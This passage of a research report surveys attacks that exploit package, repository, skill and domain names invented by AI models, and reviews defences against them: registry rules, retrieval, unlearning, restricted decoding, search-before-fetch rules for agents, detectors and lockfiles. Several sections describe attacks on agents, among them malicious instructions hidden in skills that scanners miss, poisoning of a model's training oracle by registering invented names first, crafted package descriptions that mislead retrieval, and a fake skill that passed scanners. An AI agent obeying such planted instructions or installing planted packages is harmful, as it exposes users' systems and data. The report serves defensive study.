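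npm also has a broader similarity filter that it has not documented. Pkg Stats' *can-i-publish* describes a tool for testing names against it. One example is dxkit, which looks free but which npm rejects, apparently because it resembles degit, pdfkit and exit. All three are two edits away.

The list that Churilov disclosed in April 2026 allows a rough test of these rules. It contained 109 Python names by his first count and 121 by his later one. PyPI's security team found that 41 of them were open to registration, so PyPI would have refused about two thirds. That fraction slightly overstates the effect of the rules, because three of the names turned out to belong to existing packages.

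Socket judged that an outsider could register 12 of the 18 disclosed names on npm. Of the other six, four had the Ember organisation's prefix, one was an existing package, and npm already held one for security reasons, so similarity rules protected none of them. But Socket doesn't run npm, and its review may not have accounted for the undocumented filter, so the true number could be lower than 12.

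Stricter rules would catch more invented names but also reject more legitimate ones. PyPI's maintainers once used software to flag new names that resembled existing ones, but they dropped it because it raised too many false alarms to be useful even for manual review. Developers like short names, and many short names are within two edits of each other. A more selective tool, SpellBound, also uses download counts and had a false-positive rate of 0.5%. At that rate, it would have raised about 650 false alarms for the 130,000 projects created on PyPI in 2025, or fewer than two a day. But SpellBound looks for imitations of popular packages, so it would miss invented names that don't resemble a well-known one.

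Attackers can respond by trying names until PyPI accepts one. PyPI's public interfaces do not show the list of prohibited names, as a contributor explains in *Checking if a package name is allowed or forbidden/reserved on PyPI*. Because uploads are free, this secrecy hardly slows attackers, but it makes PyPI's protection harder to measure for researchers, who usually avoid registering names.

### What happens to a name after malware

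Models still suggest at least 23 package names that once hosted malware, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. The two registries treat such names differently.

npm replaces the malware with a harmless package of its own, usually numbered 0.0.1-security. The notice in npm's *security-holder* explains that the original contained malicious code. On PyPI, administrators delete the project and often prohibit reuse of its name, according to PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024).

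Both methods stop another attacker from registering the name, but they affect someone who follows a model's advice differently. On npm, the installation succeeds, and a developer or agent may not notice the problem until the program can't find the functions it needs. On PyPI, the installation fails immediately, but the error is the same as for a name that never existed, so nothing warns the user that an attacker has used the name before. On npm, anyone who looks up the package can see that warning in the placeholder.

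Both systems have gaps. npm uses a second, looser kind of placeholder for names that another package used to occupy. The notice in npm's *Security holding package* reads "we'll probably give it to you if you want it", so an attacker with a plausible story could ask for the name. PyPI prohibits names "often" but not always, and Churilov does not report whether it blocks the ten names he found. When developers delete their own PyPI projects, anyone can take the names. ReversingLabs describes attackers who reused the name termcolour this way.

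PyPI could close one gap by prohibiting the name of every project it removes for malware. Few honest developers would miss those names.

Registries can also mistakenly put placeholders on real packages. In June 2026, an error in npm's tools marked at least 13 real packages with one-character names as security placeholders and made the placeholder their default version. *npm Tooling Bug Incorrectly Marks One-Character Packages as Security Holders* (Gooding, 2026) found no sign that anyone had compromised the packages, and npm corrected the error the same day.

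These measures begin only after someone has found the malware, but PyPI can then act quickly. Since August 2024, its administrators have been able to quarantine a project, which hides it from installers and stops its owner from changing it. They can reverse a quarantine, but they restored only one of the first 140 or so projects they quarantined. In 2025, PyPI dealt with 66% of more than 2,000 malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. But it has only one full-time safety employee, and people create between 8,000 and 24,000 projects a month, so it relies heavily on outsiders to report problems.

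A spam campaign in 2025 shows how long that can take. PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) describes how someone opened more than 250 accounts and published 1,525 empty projects, beginning on June 26. PyPI's administrators first heard of the projects on July 8, from a user whose AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, had recommended one. Another 28 projects appeared after that report.

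PyPI thinks the names may have come from the commands of popular tools, which often differ from the tools' package names, as with Lanyado's huggingface-cli. The projects contained no code, so they did no direct harm, but PyPI suspects they were a rehearsal for a later attack. It removed them and stopped accepting email addresses from inbox.ru. The ban also blocked inbox.ru's honest customers, and the spammer could switch to another provider.

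### Logs of failed requests

Registries could use their logs of failed requests to decide which names to block. Testing a model shows only how often it suggests a name. The number of failed requests for that name also reflects how many people ask a question that prompts it and act on the answer, so it comes close to measuring how many victims a planted package would have.

A contributor to PyPI's issue tracker relayed a proposal to block new project names, or require approval for them, if they already receive a significant number of failed requests. The registry would not need to know whether a model, a typo or a company's misconfigured build system caused the requests, since an attacker could exploit any of them.

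The rule would sometimes stop the wrong person. Developers and their colleagues may try to install their own project before they publish it. Anyone could also send thousands of requests for a rival's planned name to get it blocked. Requiring approval would be fairer than an automatic block, but it would add to the work of a very small team.

The logs would be just as useful to an attacker, especially because they include the names of companies' private packages. Nesbitt has heard people call the logs "toxic waste". A registry can avoid most of this danger by using the counts internally and never publishing the names.

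### Registering the names first

Defenders can also register names themselves, as Will Leinweber did with the Ruby package bundle. chris.partridge.tech's *Typosquatting NLTK on PyPI* describes how a security specialist registered ntlk on PyPI after mistyping nltk, a popular language-processing library, that way three times in a row. The package only recorded each installation and showed the user the correct name. In about seven months, it recorded 28,839 installations from 10,938 internet addresses.

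PyPI then removed the package, because it forbids even harmless typosquatting, and blocked the name. The specialist accepts that this is safer, since nobody can take over a blocked name, while a placeholder protects users only as long as its owner stays honest and keeps control of the account. npm's *Dispute Resolution* policy also forbids publishing packages just to reserve names, although npm doesn't search for offenders. Outsiders who find risky names should therefore report them to the registry instead of registering them.

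No single registry can block a domain name under every ending, so companies that want to keep invented domains from attackers usually have to buy them. The table shows the estimated yearly cost of holding the domains that Unit 42 found for 913 brands, assuming $12 per domain. It uses both the headline figure of 250,000 domains from Unit 42's report and the maximum of 87,600 that the report's breakdown supports.

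| Domains to hold | Yearly cost if there are 250,000 | Yearly cost if there are 87,600 |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | $3 million | $1.05 million |
| Those that several models repeat, if these are 19% | $570,000 | $200,000 |
| Those that several models repeat, if these are 0.7% | $21,000 | $7,400 |

In the 2024 package study, 19% of invented names came from more than one of 16 models. Li and Gao found that the bad domains from different models overlapped by 0.7% on average. Unit 42 does not report how many of the domains both of its models produced.

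Holding only the domains that models suggest repeatedly costs far less and may still prevent much of the harm. In Churilov's package data, fewer than 5% of the names accounted for 42% of the mentions. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for domains.

Even the full list would cost only about $3,300 a year per brand, but each brand would need some 270 domains. *The Guardians of Name Street* found that 447 of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, held 19,523 defensive domains, or about 44 each. Almost 200 of those companies held fewer than ten. New models would also invent new domains, and the owner would have to keep paying for the old ones or let others register them.

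A watchlist is cheaper than buying the domains. Checking 250,000 domains once a day takes about three lookups a second, and the company spends nothing more until someone registers one. But a watchlist can't stop a registration, and the remedies afterward are slow. A sensible compromise is to buy the few domains that several models repeat and watch the rest.

### Why domain disputes come late

A company can ask a phishing site's domain registrar or web host to take the site down. Either may act within hours if the evidence is clear, but there is usually no clear evidence until the site is already collecting passwords.

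For .com and many other endings, a trademark owner can file a complaint under the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy. The owner must prove that the domain is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in the domain, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. A panel can then cancel the domain or transfer it to the owner. A case typically takes about two months, far longer than many phishing domains stay active.

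A company can't use either procedure until someone registers the domain, which may happen weeks after a model first invents it. A successful dispute still has some value, because it keeps another criminal from getting the domain.

### Should researchers publish the names they find?

A public list of the names that models suggest helps registries, security companies and model makers block them, but it also saves attackers the work of finding them. Churilov's accidental publication of such a list had no detectable effect on registrations, though his test could have detected only a large effect. Attackers could produce a similar list with little effort, so secrecy offers limited protection.

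Blocking names before they are published matters more than whether they are published at all, because attackers cannot register a blocked name. Churilov tried to follow this order by sending his list to PyPI and Socket before publication, but he accidentally made it public a day later. He could not report it properly to npm because its security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports and its support site sent him to a bug-bounty program that did not suit academic research. npm could easily provide a working channel for such lists.

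The current version of his paper contains no invented name that an outsider could register. Researchers can publish rates and methods without listing such names, and share the names privately with people who need to check the results.

### Unique names on code hosts

Spira and colleagues propose that sites such as GitHub make repository names unique. A site could remove owner names from its addresses, or keep them but forbid people to reuse someone else's repository name. An attacker could then no longer publish a copy of example-notes from a new account.

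Either version would break ordinary uses of GitHub. Developers who want to change someone else's project usually start by copying it to their own account, normally under the same name. Unrelated projects also share names, as happened with one of the projects in the researchers' tests. If the first person to use a name owned it everywhere, an attacker could claim a promising name before the real project did.

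Requiring unique names would not stop the attack on skills either. In the OpenClaw trials, the assistant's wrong identifiers did not belong to any genuine skill, so the rule would have let an attacker register them. PyPI already requires unique names, and slopsquatting still works there.

GitHub could instead protect popular projects against the most predictable wrong guess, which is that the owner has the same name as the project. If example-notes became popular, GitHub could stop anyone from opening an account called example-notes and creating a repository of the same name there. This would affect few honest users, but the account might already exist, and an attacker could switch to the next most likely wrong path.

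Spira and colleagues also suggest that platforms register likely wrong names themselves and redirect them to the real resource. This would be especially useful for skills, because the wrong identifier is often the display name with hyphens. ClawHub could reserve that identifier for the skill's publisher, but it would need a way to settle conflicts between skills with the same display name. Otherwise, an attacker could copy a skill's display name and claim the redirect.

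### Prefixes that nobody checked

An organisation's prefix, such as Ember's, can protect every name under it, including names no one has thought of yet, but only if the registry checks who is publishing.

The marketplace ClawHub requires the prefix in a plugin's name to match the plugin's publisher (OpenClaw, *Using ClawHub*). Plugins are add-ons that can run code. In June 2026, the security company Manifold Security found that ClawHub had not enforced this rule for all existing plugins. Of the 1,508 plugins, 557 had a prefix, and 23 of those used @openclaw or @clawhub, the official prefixes of the OpenClaw assistant and ClawHub, but belonged to unrelated accounts (Underhill, 2026, *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*).

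Manifold reviewed all 23 and found no malicious code. It reported them on June 17, and within two days ClawHub had removed them from its listings and added a procedure for disputing a prefix, according to HEAL Security. There is no evidence that a model had suggested any of these plugins. But if a model had invented a plausible name under @openclaw, an attacker could have exploited both the model's mistake and people's trust in the prefix.

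### Scanning skills for hidden instructions

Marketplaces can also scan what people publish. ClawHub began working with the scanning service VirusTotal after attackers filled parts of the marketplace with malware. Unit 42 found identical malicious content in most of the skills from a single publisher. ClawHub also uses a scanner called ClawScan, and on June 1, 2026 it announced a partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA to screen skills.

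Scanners are good at recognising known malicious programs, but malicious instructions to an agent are harder to detect because they can be ordinary English sentences. For example, "Run the setup check before you start" can be harmless or an attack, depending on what the check does. A scanner strict enough to block such attacks would also reject many legitimate installation guides. Attackers can also publish a harmless skill and change it later, or make it fetch its instructions from their own server after the scan.

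The security company AIR created a fake skill to test how far an unknown skill could spread. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's count, reached 26,000 agents. The skill was harmless, so the result doesn't measure how often those scanners miss malicious ones. Marketplaces could measure that by planting harmless imitations of real attacks among ordinary skills and counting how many the scanner misses. They could also count the legitimate skills it rejects.

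## Can models and agents be made to invent fewer names?

Models and agents can be made to invent fewer names, often far fewer, although every method so far has a drawback or a gap. Developers can show a model real package names before it answers, have it check its answer afterwards, retrain it, or block nonexistent names while it writes. Researchers have tested these methods mainly on small open models, so it is unclear how much they would help large commercial ones. Agents can also search for an address before fetching anything.

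### Supplying real names and checking the answer

Retrieval adds outside information to a model's prompt. Software compares the user's question with the descriptions of packages in a registry, picks the closest matches and puts them in the prompt. The model can then use the name of a real package, such as an invoice library, instead of making one up, but it may still not use the packages listed.

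In self-checking, the model answers, then classifies the packages it named as real or invented, and answers again if it classifies any as invented. The check uses no outside information, so a model that gives a false name with high confidence will probably classify it as real.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues tested retrieval and self-checking in 2024 on two small models released in 2023. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that retrieval lowered DeepSeek Coder 6.7B's share of invented names from 16.14% to 12.24%. Self-checking lowered CodeLlama 7B's rate only from 26.28% to 25.51%.

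Liu and colleagues then tested both methods on five models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Another model wrote the questions, which were meant to provoke invented names. The table shows the share of package names that did not exist.

| Model | No defence | Retrieval | Self-checking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder | 8.39% | 5.77% | 7.55% | 6.17% |
| CodeLlama | 6.27% | 5.94% | 3.98% | 1.30% |
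| Qwen2.5 Coder | 3.25% | 3.33% | 1.95% | 2.54% |
| Llama 3 | 4.93% | 4.79% | 3.93% | 4.34% |
| Llama 3.1 | 5.71% | 5.15% | 4.22% | 4.76% |

CodeLlama reached 1.30% partly by recommending much less. With both defences, it named 228 real packages instead of 941. Retrieval made answers take 10 to 70% longer, and self-checking made them take 5 to 94% longer.

Retrieval did better in the tests by Djire and colleagues, cutting the average rate for eight small models from 29.7% to 18.1%. In Python, Ruby and Rust, it lowered the rate in 23 of 24 combinations of model and language. But in JavaScript it raised the rate for seven of the eight models, and the average rose from 23.4% to 36.1%. The researchers suspect that the index of npm packages or the retrieval settings caused the increase. A team that relies on retrieval therefore needs to test it separately for each language.

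Self-checking brought the average down to 25.6%. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, did equally well without extra rounds of checking. The effect of self-checking also varied widely. In Python, it cut Llama 3.1 8B's rate from 24.5% to 10.8% but raised DeepSeek Coder 6.7B's from 12.6% to 26.4%. These figures come from requests for a list of packages. When the models wrote whole programs, self-checking increased the number of both invented and real packages.

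Djire and colleagues also asked the models to install packages with invented names. A user who copies a command from a faulty skill, like the ones that spread react-codeshift, makes much the same request. Without a defence, 47 to 93% of the names in the answers did not exist. Retrieval cut the rate for Gemma 3 4B in Python from 77.2% to 11.4%, but in Ruby every model's rate stayed at 64% or more.

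Retrieval or self-checking gave the best result in 29 of the 32 combinations in this test. The other defences only changed how the model chose its tokens and did not check whether a package existed. A false name in the request makes the same name more likely in the answer.

One of these other defences compares the predictions of a model's earlier and later layers and favours tokens that the later layers support more strongly. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) reports that this reduced package errors by up to 6.5% in Python compared with greedy decoding. However, Djire and colleagues found a higher average rate with it than with ordinary sampling, 27.6% against 24.7%. Their test may have understated its effect, because they used a fixed threshold to decide when to intervene, whereas the original method learns when to intervene.

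### Fine-tuning on valid names

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on selected examples. In the 2024 study, the examples were answers that contained only real packages. The next table shows how fine-tuning affected the two models' invented names and their scores on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. The score is the share of tasks a model solves on its first attempt.

| Model | Invented names before | Invented names after | HumanEval before | HumanEval after |
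|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 16.14% | 2.66% | 72.6% | 45.7% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.28% | 10.27% | 18.3% | 4.3% |

Fine-tuning reduced invented names far more than retrieval or self-checking did in that study, but it made the models much less capable. DeepSeek Coder failed more than a third of the tasks it had previously solved, and CodeLlama failed about three quarters. When Liu and colleagues tried the fine-tuned models in 2026, the models ignored the required answer format so often that the researchers could not run their main test on them.

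These results come from small, old models and one training recipe, and a more careful recipe might do less damage. A company would still have to repeat the fine-tuning for each new model and keep the examples up to date.

### Unlearning the invented ones

Unlearning also changes a trained model, but it targets behaviour that the model's makers want to remove. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) presents adaptive unlearning, a version that works in a loop and needs no human-written examples.

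1. The model answers a set of coding questions and lists the packages that its code needs.
2. Software looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI's package list and labels it real or invented.
3. Training makes the tokens of real names more likely and those of invented names less likely. It also trains on the rest of the text, to keep the model's other behaviour stable.
4. When a question no longer produces invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the loop continues.

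The labels allow the training to discourage an invented library name without discouraging a real one in the same sentence. A DeepSeek Coder model with 7 billion parameters originally invented 21.23% of the names it gave. Encouraging real names alone lowered that rate to 12.1%, discouraging invented names alone lowered it to 12.4%, and doing both lowered it to 2.56%.

The model's average score on four coding tests rose from 67.0% to 68.6%. In a larger DeepSeek model, with 16 billion parameters, the share of invented names fell from 27.75% to 6.13%, but the coding average also fell, from 77.4% to 73.2%. The researchers suggest that the larger model's score fell because it uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the training affected its parts unevenly, but they did not test this explanation.

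When the questions were not reworded, the smaller model still invented more than 10% of its names in a separate comparison, against 3.9% after six rounds of rewording.

The test was narrow, though. The researchers trained on 20 Python questions chosen because they provoked invented names, then tested on 40 rewordings of them that ChatGPT wrote. The effect carried over to the new wordings, but the researchers did not test it on new tasks.

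The change also affected more than package names. The researchers used KL divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed, to measure how far the model's output probabilities had moved from the original. For the smaller model, it was 1.42 for package recommendations and 0.08 for code, which supports their claim that ordinary coding changed little. But it was 0.99 for general instructions, and they did not test whether those answers had become worse.

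### When an attacker registers the name first

Adaptive unlearning uses the registry as its oracle, the reference for which names are valid. An attacker can corrupt the oracle by registering a name the model has invented before the model's makers copy the package list. Spracklen and colleagues call this oracle poisoning.

Suppose a model keeps inventing the name example-invoice-reader. The training discourages the name if nobody has registered it, but if an attacker has, the software labels it real and the training makes the model recommend it more often. Nothing in the training process would reveal the mistake. Removing the package from PyPI would protect users from the malware, but the model would keep suggesting the name until someone retrained it.

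People registered only about 1% of the invented names in Churilov's data within six months, so few names are likely to be affected at any time. But an attacker would choose names that models suggest often, so even a few registrations could matter a lot.

Spracklen and colleagues recommend that model makers check the package list for planted names before training. Using a list from before the model's release would also help, because it can't include names that attackers registered after questioning that model. It could still include names they had learned from earlier models, and it would leave out every genuine package published since.

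Retrieval has the same weakness. An attacker who publishes a package under a name that models invent can write a description that matches common questions, and the retrieval software may then add the package to the prompt as if it were legitimate.

### Restricting output to known names

Developers can also make it impossible for a model to write a name that is not on a list. At each step, software works out which tokens could still lead to a listed name and sets the probability of all others to zero. If A is the set of allowed tokens and pᵢ is the original probability of token i, the new probability of each allowed token is

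p′ᵢ = pᵢ / Σⱼ∈A pⱼ

For example, suppose a list contains example-reader and example-table, and the model has written "example-". It gives the next token a 60% chance of being "loader", 30% of being "reader" and 10% of being "table". No listed name begins with example-loader, so the software blocks that token. The probability of "reader" then rises to 75% and that of "table" to 25%. The software also stops the model from ending the name before it matches a listed one in full.

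Liu and colleagues tested this with their system, PackMonitor, and a list of 706,618 PyPI names. PackMonitor reads the answer as the model writes it and applies the restriction only after "pip install" in a block of code. To save time, it turns the list into a compact lookup structure in advance, which takes about four seconds to build but less than a tenth of a second to load from a saved copy. Loading took a quarter of a second with three million names, so the size of a registry is not a serious obstacle.

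None of the five models gave an invented name under the restriction. The restriction added 0.06 to 0.58 seconds (7 to 28%) to answer times. The models' HumanEval scores did not change, as expected, since it does not affect ordinary code.

The zero follows from PackMonitor's design and applies only to the part of the answer that PackMonitor controls. It does not cover import statements, files that list dependencies, or the work of agents. Most answers in the 2024 study contained no install command, so a model could still import an invented library in its code, which the user might then install by hand.

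A package on the list may also be wrong for the task. In the example above, the model would have named a package that does not exist, and the restriction pushed it towards example-reader, which may do something else. Liu and colleagues checked whether packages existed, but not whether the replacements suited the task.

A fixed list of package names goes out of date. PyPI had about 857,000 packages in July 2026, so the list in the test would have lacked at least 150,000 of them. A model restricted to that list could not write an install command for any of those packages, even if the user asked for one by name. Updating the list every day would solve this, but it would also admit malicious packages within a day of their publication. A company could avoid much of the problem by using a list of packages that its own staff have approved, but they would have to maintain it.

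The method also requires control over how the model picks its tokens. Someone who runs an open model has that control, but users of a commercial assistant usually have to wait for its maker to add the restriction.

Researchers have tried similar restrictions on the functions and settings inside libraries, with smaller gains. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) reports that the restrictions cut the rate of invented features by 0.7 percentage points on one set of coding problems and added 12 seconds. On another set, they cut the rate by 3.7 points and added about twice as much time.

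### Searching before every fetch

Agents can compensate for a model's poor memory by looking up an address before using it. Spira and colleagues recommend that assistants always do this, and the security company SOCRadar gives businesses the same advice.

An agent asked to download a project plans its actions, fills in the address, fetches the files and reads them. The mistake happens when the model fills in the address from memory, so the agent has to search for the address after deciding it needs the project but before writing the download command. A check after the download may be too late, because the agent may already have read the attacker's instructions.

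The simplest version of the rule is a sentence in the agent's standing instructions, but the model may not follow it. A stricter version would be built into the software that runs the agent's tools, which could block any download unless the address had appeared in the user's request or in a search result. The model could then no longer skip the search and use an address from memory.

In the tests of Cursor CLI with different wordings, about 36% of all paths were wrong. If the requests where it skipped the search were no harder than the rest, a rule requiring a search every time would have cut this to about 7%. The rule would also make every download take longer, but the study does not measure by how much.

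The rule still fails when several projects share a name, because a search can't show which one the user wants. For one such project, Spira and colleagues found that three models chose the wrong one in 47 to 55% of trials, even when the request was phrased as a question, one of the safest wordings. The wrong project may be harmless, but an attacker can also create a project with the same name and try to get it into the search results.

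The agent could solve this by showing the user the candidates with their owners and descriptions. OpenClaw can in theory list several matching skills and let the user choose, but Spira and colleagues never saw it do so in their trials. Asking only when there is more than one plausible match would interrupt users much less than asking every time.

### Will better models solve the problem?

Better training could remove some of these mistakes, but there is little sign of this in the package data so far. The best of Churilov's 2026 models did only about as well as the best model of 2024. Progress on other facts has not clearly carried over to package names. OpenAI reported improvements of 45 to 80% on tests of factual accuracy when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, as Spracklen and colleagues note, but the later GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented names among Churilov's five models.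 Larger models in the same family may do better at higher reasoning settings.

Spracklen and colleagues also cite a theory that models hallucinate because their training rewards likely text more than admitting uncertainty. If that is right, a larger model trained the same way would have learned more names but would still guess when it hadn't learned the right one.

New resources are a separate problem. At the rate people create projects on PyPI, training data that ended six months ago lacks some 50,000 to 140,000 projects from that registry alone. Most will never be widely used, but users will ask about the few that become popular. More frequent training would reduce the number of missing projects, but not to zero.

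A model doesn't have to remember every name if it recognises when to look one up. This seems to explain much of the gap in accuracy that Spira and colleagues found between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Cursor CLI. Opus searched in 73% of runs and Sonnet in 31%, and Sonnet was right every time it searched and never otherwise.

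## What checks can catch a planted resource before it does harm?

Checking that a package exists before installing it, which is the usual advice, stops few attacks. A planted package passes this check, and the packages that fail it can't harm anyone yet because they don't exist.

Suppose AI models name 10,000 packages and someone tries to install each one. If 4% of the names are invented, which is within the range for recent large models, 400 of those attempts are for invented packages. If strangers have registered 1% of the invented names, as Churilov found after about six months, the other 396 attempts would fail with an error message even without an existence check. The check stops those 396 and passes the 4 that would install a stranger's package.

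The true number could be higher or lower than 4. Churilov's 1% counts distinct names, so the calculation assumes that models suggest registered names as often as the others. An attacker would choose names that models suggest often, which would raise the number. But some registered packages are harmless, which would lower it. If the one known malicious package among Churilov's 25 is the only one, the same assumptions give one dangerous installation per 62,500 package mentions.

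An existence check is more useful when an agent adds a package to a project's files, because a false name there does nothing until someone registers it. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, describe a program that looks up each package an agent tries to add and blocks any that the registry lacks. In one test, they told Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without looking it up. Claude Code complied, and the program blocked the change. However, the program accepts any name that exists in the registry.

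### When the package exists but is the wrong one

A developer who wants to extract tables from PDF files may need the Python package tabula-py. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, points out that `pip install tabula` also succeeds, but installs an unrelated tool for formatting text tables, last updated in 2012. The mistake is easy to make because programs load tabula-py with `import tabula`. The older package isn't malicious, but a check that only confirms a package exists would pass it even if it were.

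Existence checks can also reject correct code, such as a program that loads parts of the Ember framework by names missing from npm. Schipper looked up the 34 package names that his agents had tried to install in August 2026. Only one was missing from the registries, and it was a tool he had written but never published. An early version of his script also mistook ordinary words such as "both" and "installation" for package names, and packages with those two names existed.

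### What a package's record can show

More useful checks look at whether a package is established and whether it does the job.

Age is the hardest of these signals to fake quickly, but an attacker can wait. Of the 25 invented names that people registered in Churilov's study, 24 were between 38 and 178 days old when he checked them in November. A rule that rejected packages less than 30 days old would have let all 24 through by then. A 180-day rule would have blocked all 24, but also every legitimate package less than 180 days old.

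Download counts are easier to manipulate. *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (2025) mentions a ready-made tool for inflating them on npm.

A package's link to a well-known source repository proves little, because the package's publisher supplies the link. *SourceBroken* (2025) explains that an attacker can link to a legitimate project's repository, or create a new one and use fake accounts to give it stars. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) estimates how common fake stars are. The package's name in the project's own documentation is better evidence, because an attacker would have to change that documentation to mislead anyone.

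Checking who published a package helps when the same account maintains other packages the user already trusts. A new account may belong to an attacker or a first-time developer.

Reading the description would have shown that tabula was the wrong tool. This check is less likely to catch a planted package, because the attacker knows what users will ask for and can write a description to match.

In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) combined several signals in a check that runs before an agent's `pip install` command: whether the package exists, how old it is, how closely its name resembles a popular one, whether it comes from a trusted registry and whether it has known vulnerabilities. The check caught 10 of the 11 attacks it was designed for. It missed one in which an error message recommended a plausible package that existed.

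Its name and source checks also flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI, a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The rate would probably be higher for obscure packages, which are more often new. The check covers only `pip install` commands, so an agent that installs packages another way can bypass it.

### Two detectors from 2026

Raj and Sahu built a detector for people who run coding models on their own computers. It first checks whether a package the model suggests exists on PyPI. If it does, a classifier made of 400 decision trees assesses the package's name and registry entry using ten features. Two of them, the number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link, supply 82% of the information the classifier uses.

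The F1 score measures accuracy by combining the share of warnings that are correct with the share of bad names found, and a perfect score is 1. The classifier's F1 score averaged 0.98, but a hand-written rule using only the two main features scored 0.99. Both scores are uncertain because the test data contained only 2 to 12 bad names for each model.

The detector would probably do worse against real attackers, because they can easily add a GitHub link. The maintainer count is also a poor signal, because PyPI's public interface returns zero for most projects. Raj and Sahu acknowledge that the detector would flag new, legitimate packages for months. They did not check whether the existing packages it flagged were malicious.

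The detector by Hillah and colleagues gives each warning a probability, so that a company can block the most certain cases and review the others. A name missing from PyPI starts at 98%. A package that appeared in the last 180 days and lists no author starts at 30%, as if reviewers had already seen three bad packages of this kind and seven good ones. After reviewers confirm s more bad packages and f false alarms, the probability becomes

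(3 + s) / (10 + s + f)

Twenty false alarms in a row would therefore lower it from 30% to 10%. The starting figure of 30% is the researchers' own judgement.

The researchers tested the detector on 1,734 code samples from six models. The 1,134 samples from realistic tasks, which mostly used well-known libraries, contained no invented packages. The other 600 came from prompts that named obscure or made-up libraries. When the detector checked only for missing names, 95.6% of its warnings were correct and it found 88.1% of the samples with invented names. Adding the checks on existing packages produced ten more warnings. All ten concerned two real packages, and the researchers did not judge whether either was malicious.

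This test can't show how well the detector catches planted packages, because the researchers counted every package on PyPI as genuine. Neither study tested its detector on packages that attackers had planted under invented names.

### What a false-alarm rate means when attacks are rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if almost everything it checks is harmless. Let b be the share of checked packages that are planted, c the share of planted packages that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless packages that it flags. The share of its warnings that are correct is then

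bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

In the example at the start of this section, 9,604 of the 10,000 names lead to a package, and 4 of those packages are planted. The table assumes that the detector catches all 4.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 29% |
| 0.5% | 48 | 8% |
| 10% | 960 | 0.4% |
| 30% | 2,880 | 0.1% |

*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports that existing PyPI malware detectors have false-alarm rates of 15 to 30% and give analysts more than 4,000 false alerts a week. Organisations respond by loosening the detectors or turning them off.

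Newer detectors that inspect a package's code do much better. *MalGuard* (2025) flagged 144 of 64,348 new PyPI packages, and reviewers confirmed that 113 of the 144 (78%) were malicious. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector tuned to a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Each day on PyPI, it found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised 2 false alarms. These results are for all new uploads, where malware is more common than in the example above. Field trials also can't measure how many malicious packages a detector misses.

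A high false-alarm rate is tolerable when there is little to check. For 37 days, the same detector monitored 1,596 packages used by a large software company. Its makers set the false-alarm rate to 10%, and it raised only 1.24 false alarms a day. For a developer whose agents use 34 different packages a month, as Schipper's did, a 10% rate would mean three or four false alarms a month. A package that someone has already cleared need not cause another false alarm.

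### Controls that don't depend on spotting the attack

Organisations can also restrict what people and agents may fetch, and limit the harm if they fetch the wrong thing.

| Control | Main cost | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved packages | Staff must review each addition | Repositories, skills and domains, unless the company lists them too |
| File that fixes exact versions | Someone must update it to get security fixes | The first choice of a wrong package, and all web pages |
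| Waiting period for new releases | Fixes and new features arrive late | Packages older than the wait, and usually repositories, skills and domains |
| Internal mirror without public fallback | Upkeep, and delays for new packages | Anything an agent downloads from elsewhere |
| Approval before an agent installs anything | Interruptions | Resources that an agent can fetch or read without installing |
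| Isolated environment | Setup time, and some tools may not work | Data inside the environment, and passwords typed into a fake site |
| No stored secrets | More frequent logins | Source code, documents and conversations |
| Limited network access | Upkeep of a list of allowed addresses | Damage to local files, and theft through allowed sites |
| Bookmarks | Saving each address in advance | First visits, and addresses that software uses |
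| Password manager | Setup, and occasional failures on genuine new domains | Card numbers, identity documents and malicious downloads |

A list of approved packages is the most direct defence, because an invented name won't be on it unless a reviewer also mistakes it for a real one. An internal mirror, a company's own store of packages, enforces the list automatically, but only if installers never download from the public registry directly and the mirror doesn't copy every requested package from there. Small teams may find both the list and the mirror too much work.

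Lockfiles record the exact version of each package and usually a fingerprint of its contents. They prevent a later release from replacing the one a team reviewed. But if the team chose a planted package, the lockfile ensures that everyone installs it.

Requiring skills to specify exact package versions keeps them from fetching a malicious version published after review. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an attack, demonstrated by the security company SafeDep in January 2026, in which a skill's script needs a package but doesn't specify its version. When someone reviews the skill, the package may be harmless or may not exist. The attacker later publishes a malicious version, and the script fetches it the next time it runs. Requiring exact versions would also expose invented names during the review, because a package that doesn't exist has no version to record.

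### Waiting before installing new releases

Many installers can now refuse any release that has not been public for a set time. The JavaScript installer pnpm has waited one day by default since version 11, according to mcollina's *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*. *package manager trends* (2026) reports that Dependabot, GitHub's tool for automatic updates, made three days its default in August 2026. Before then, Dependabot users had to turn the delay on themselves. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had done so, and most of the delays they set were seven days.

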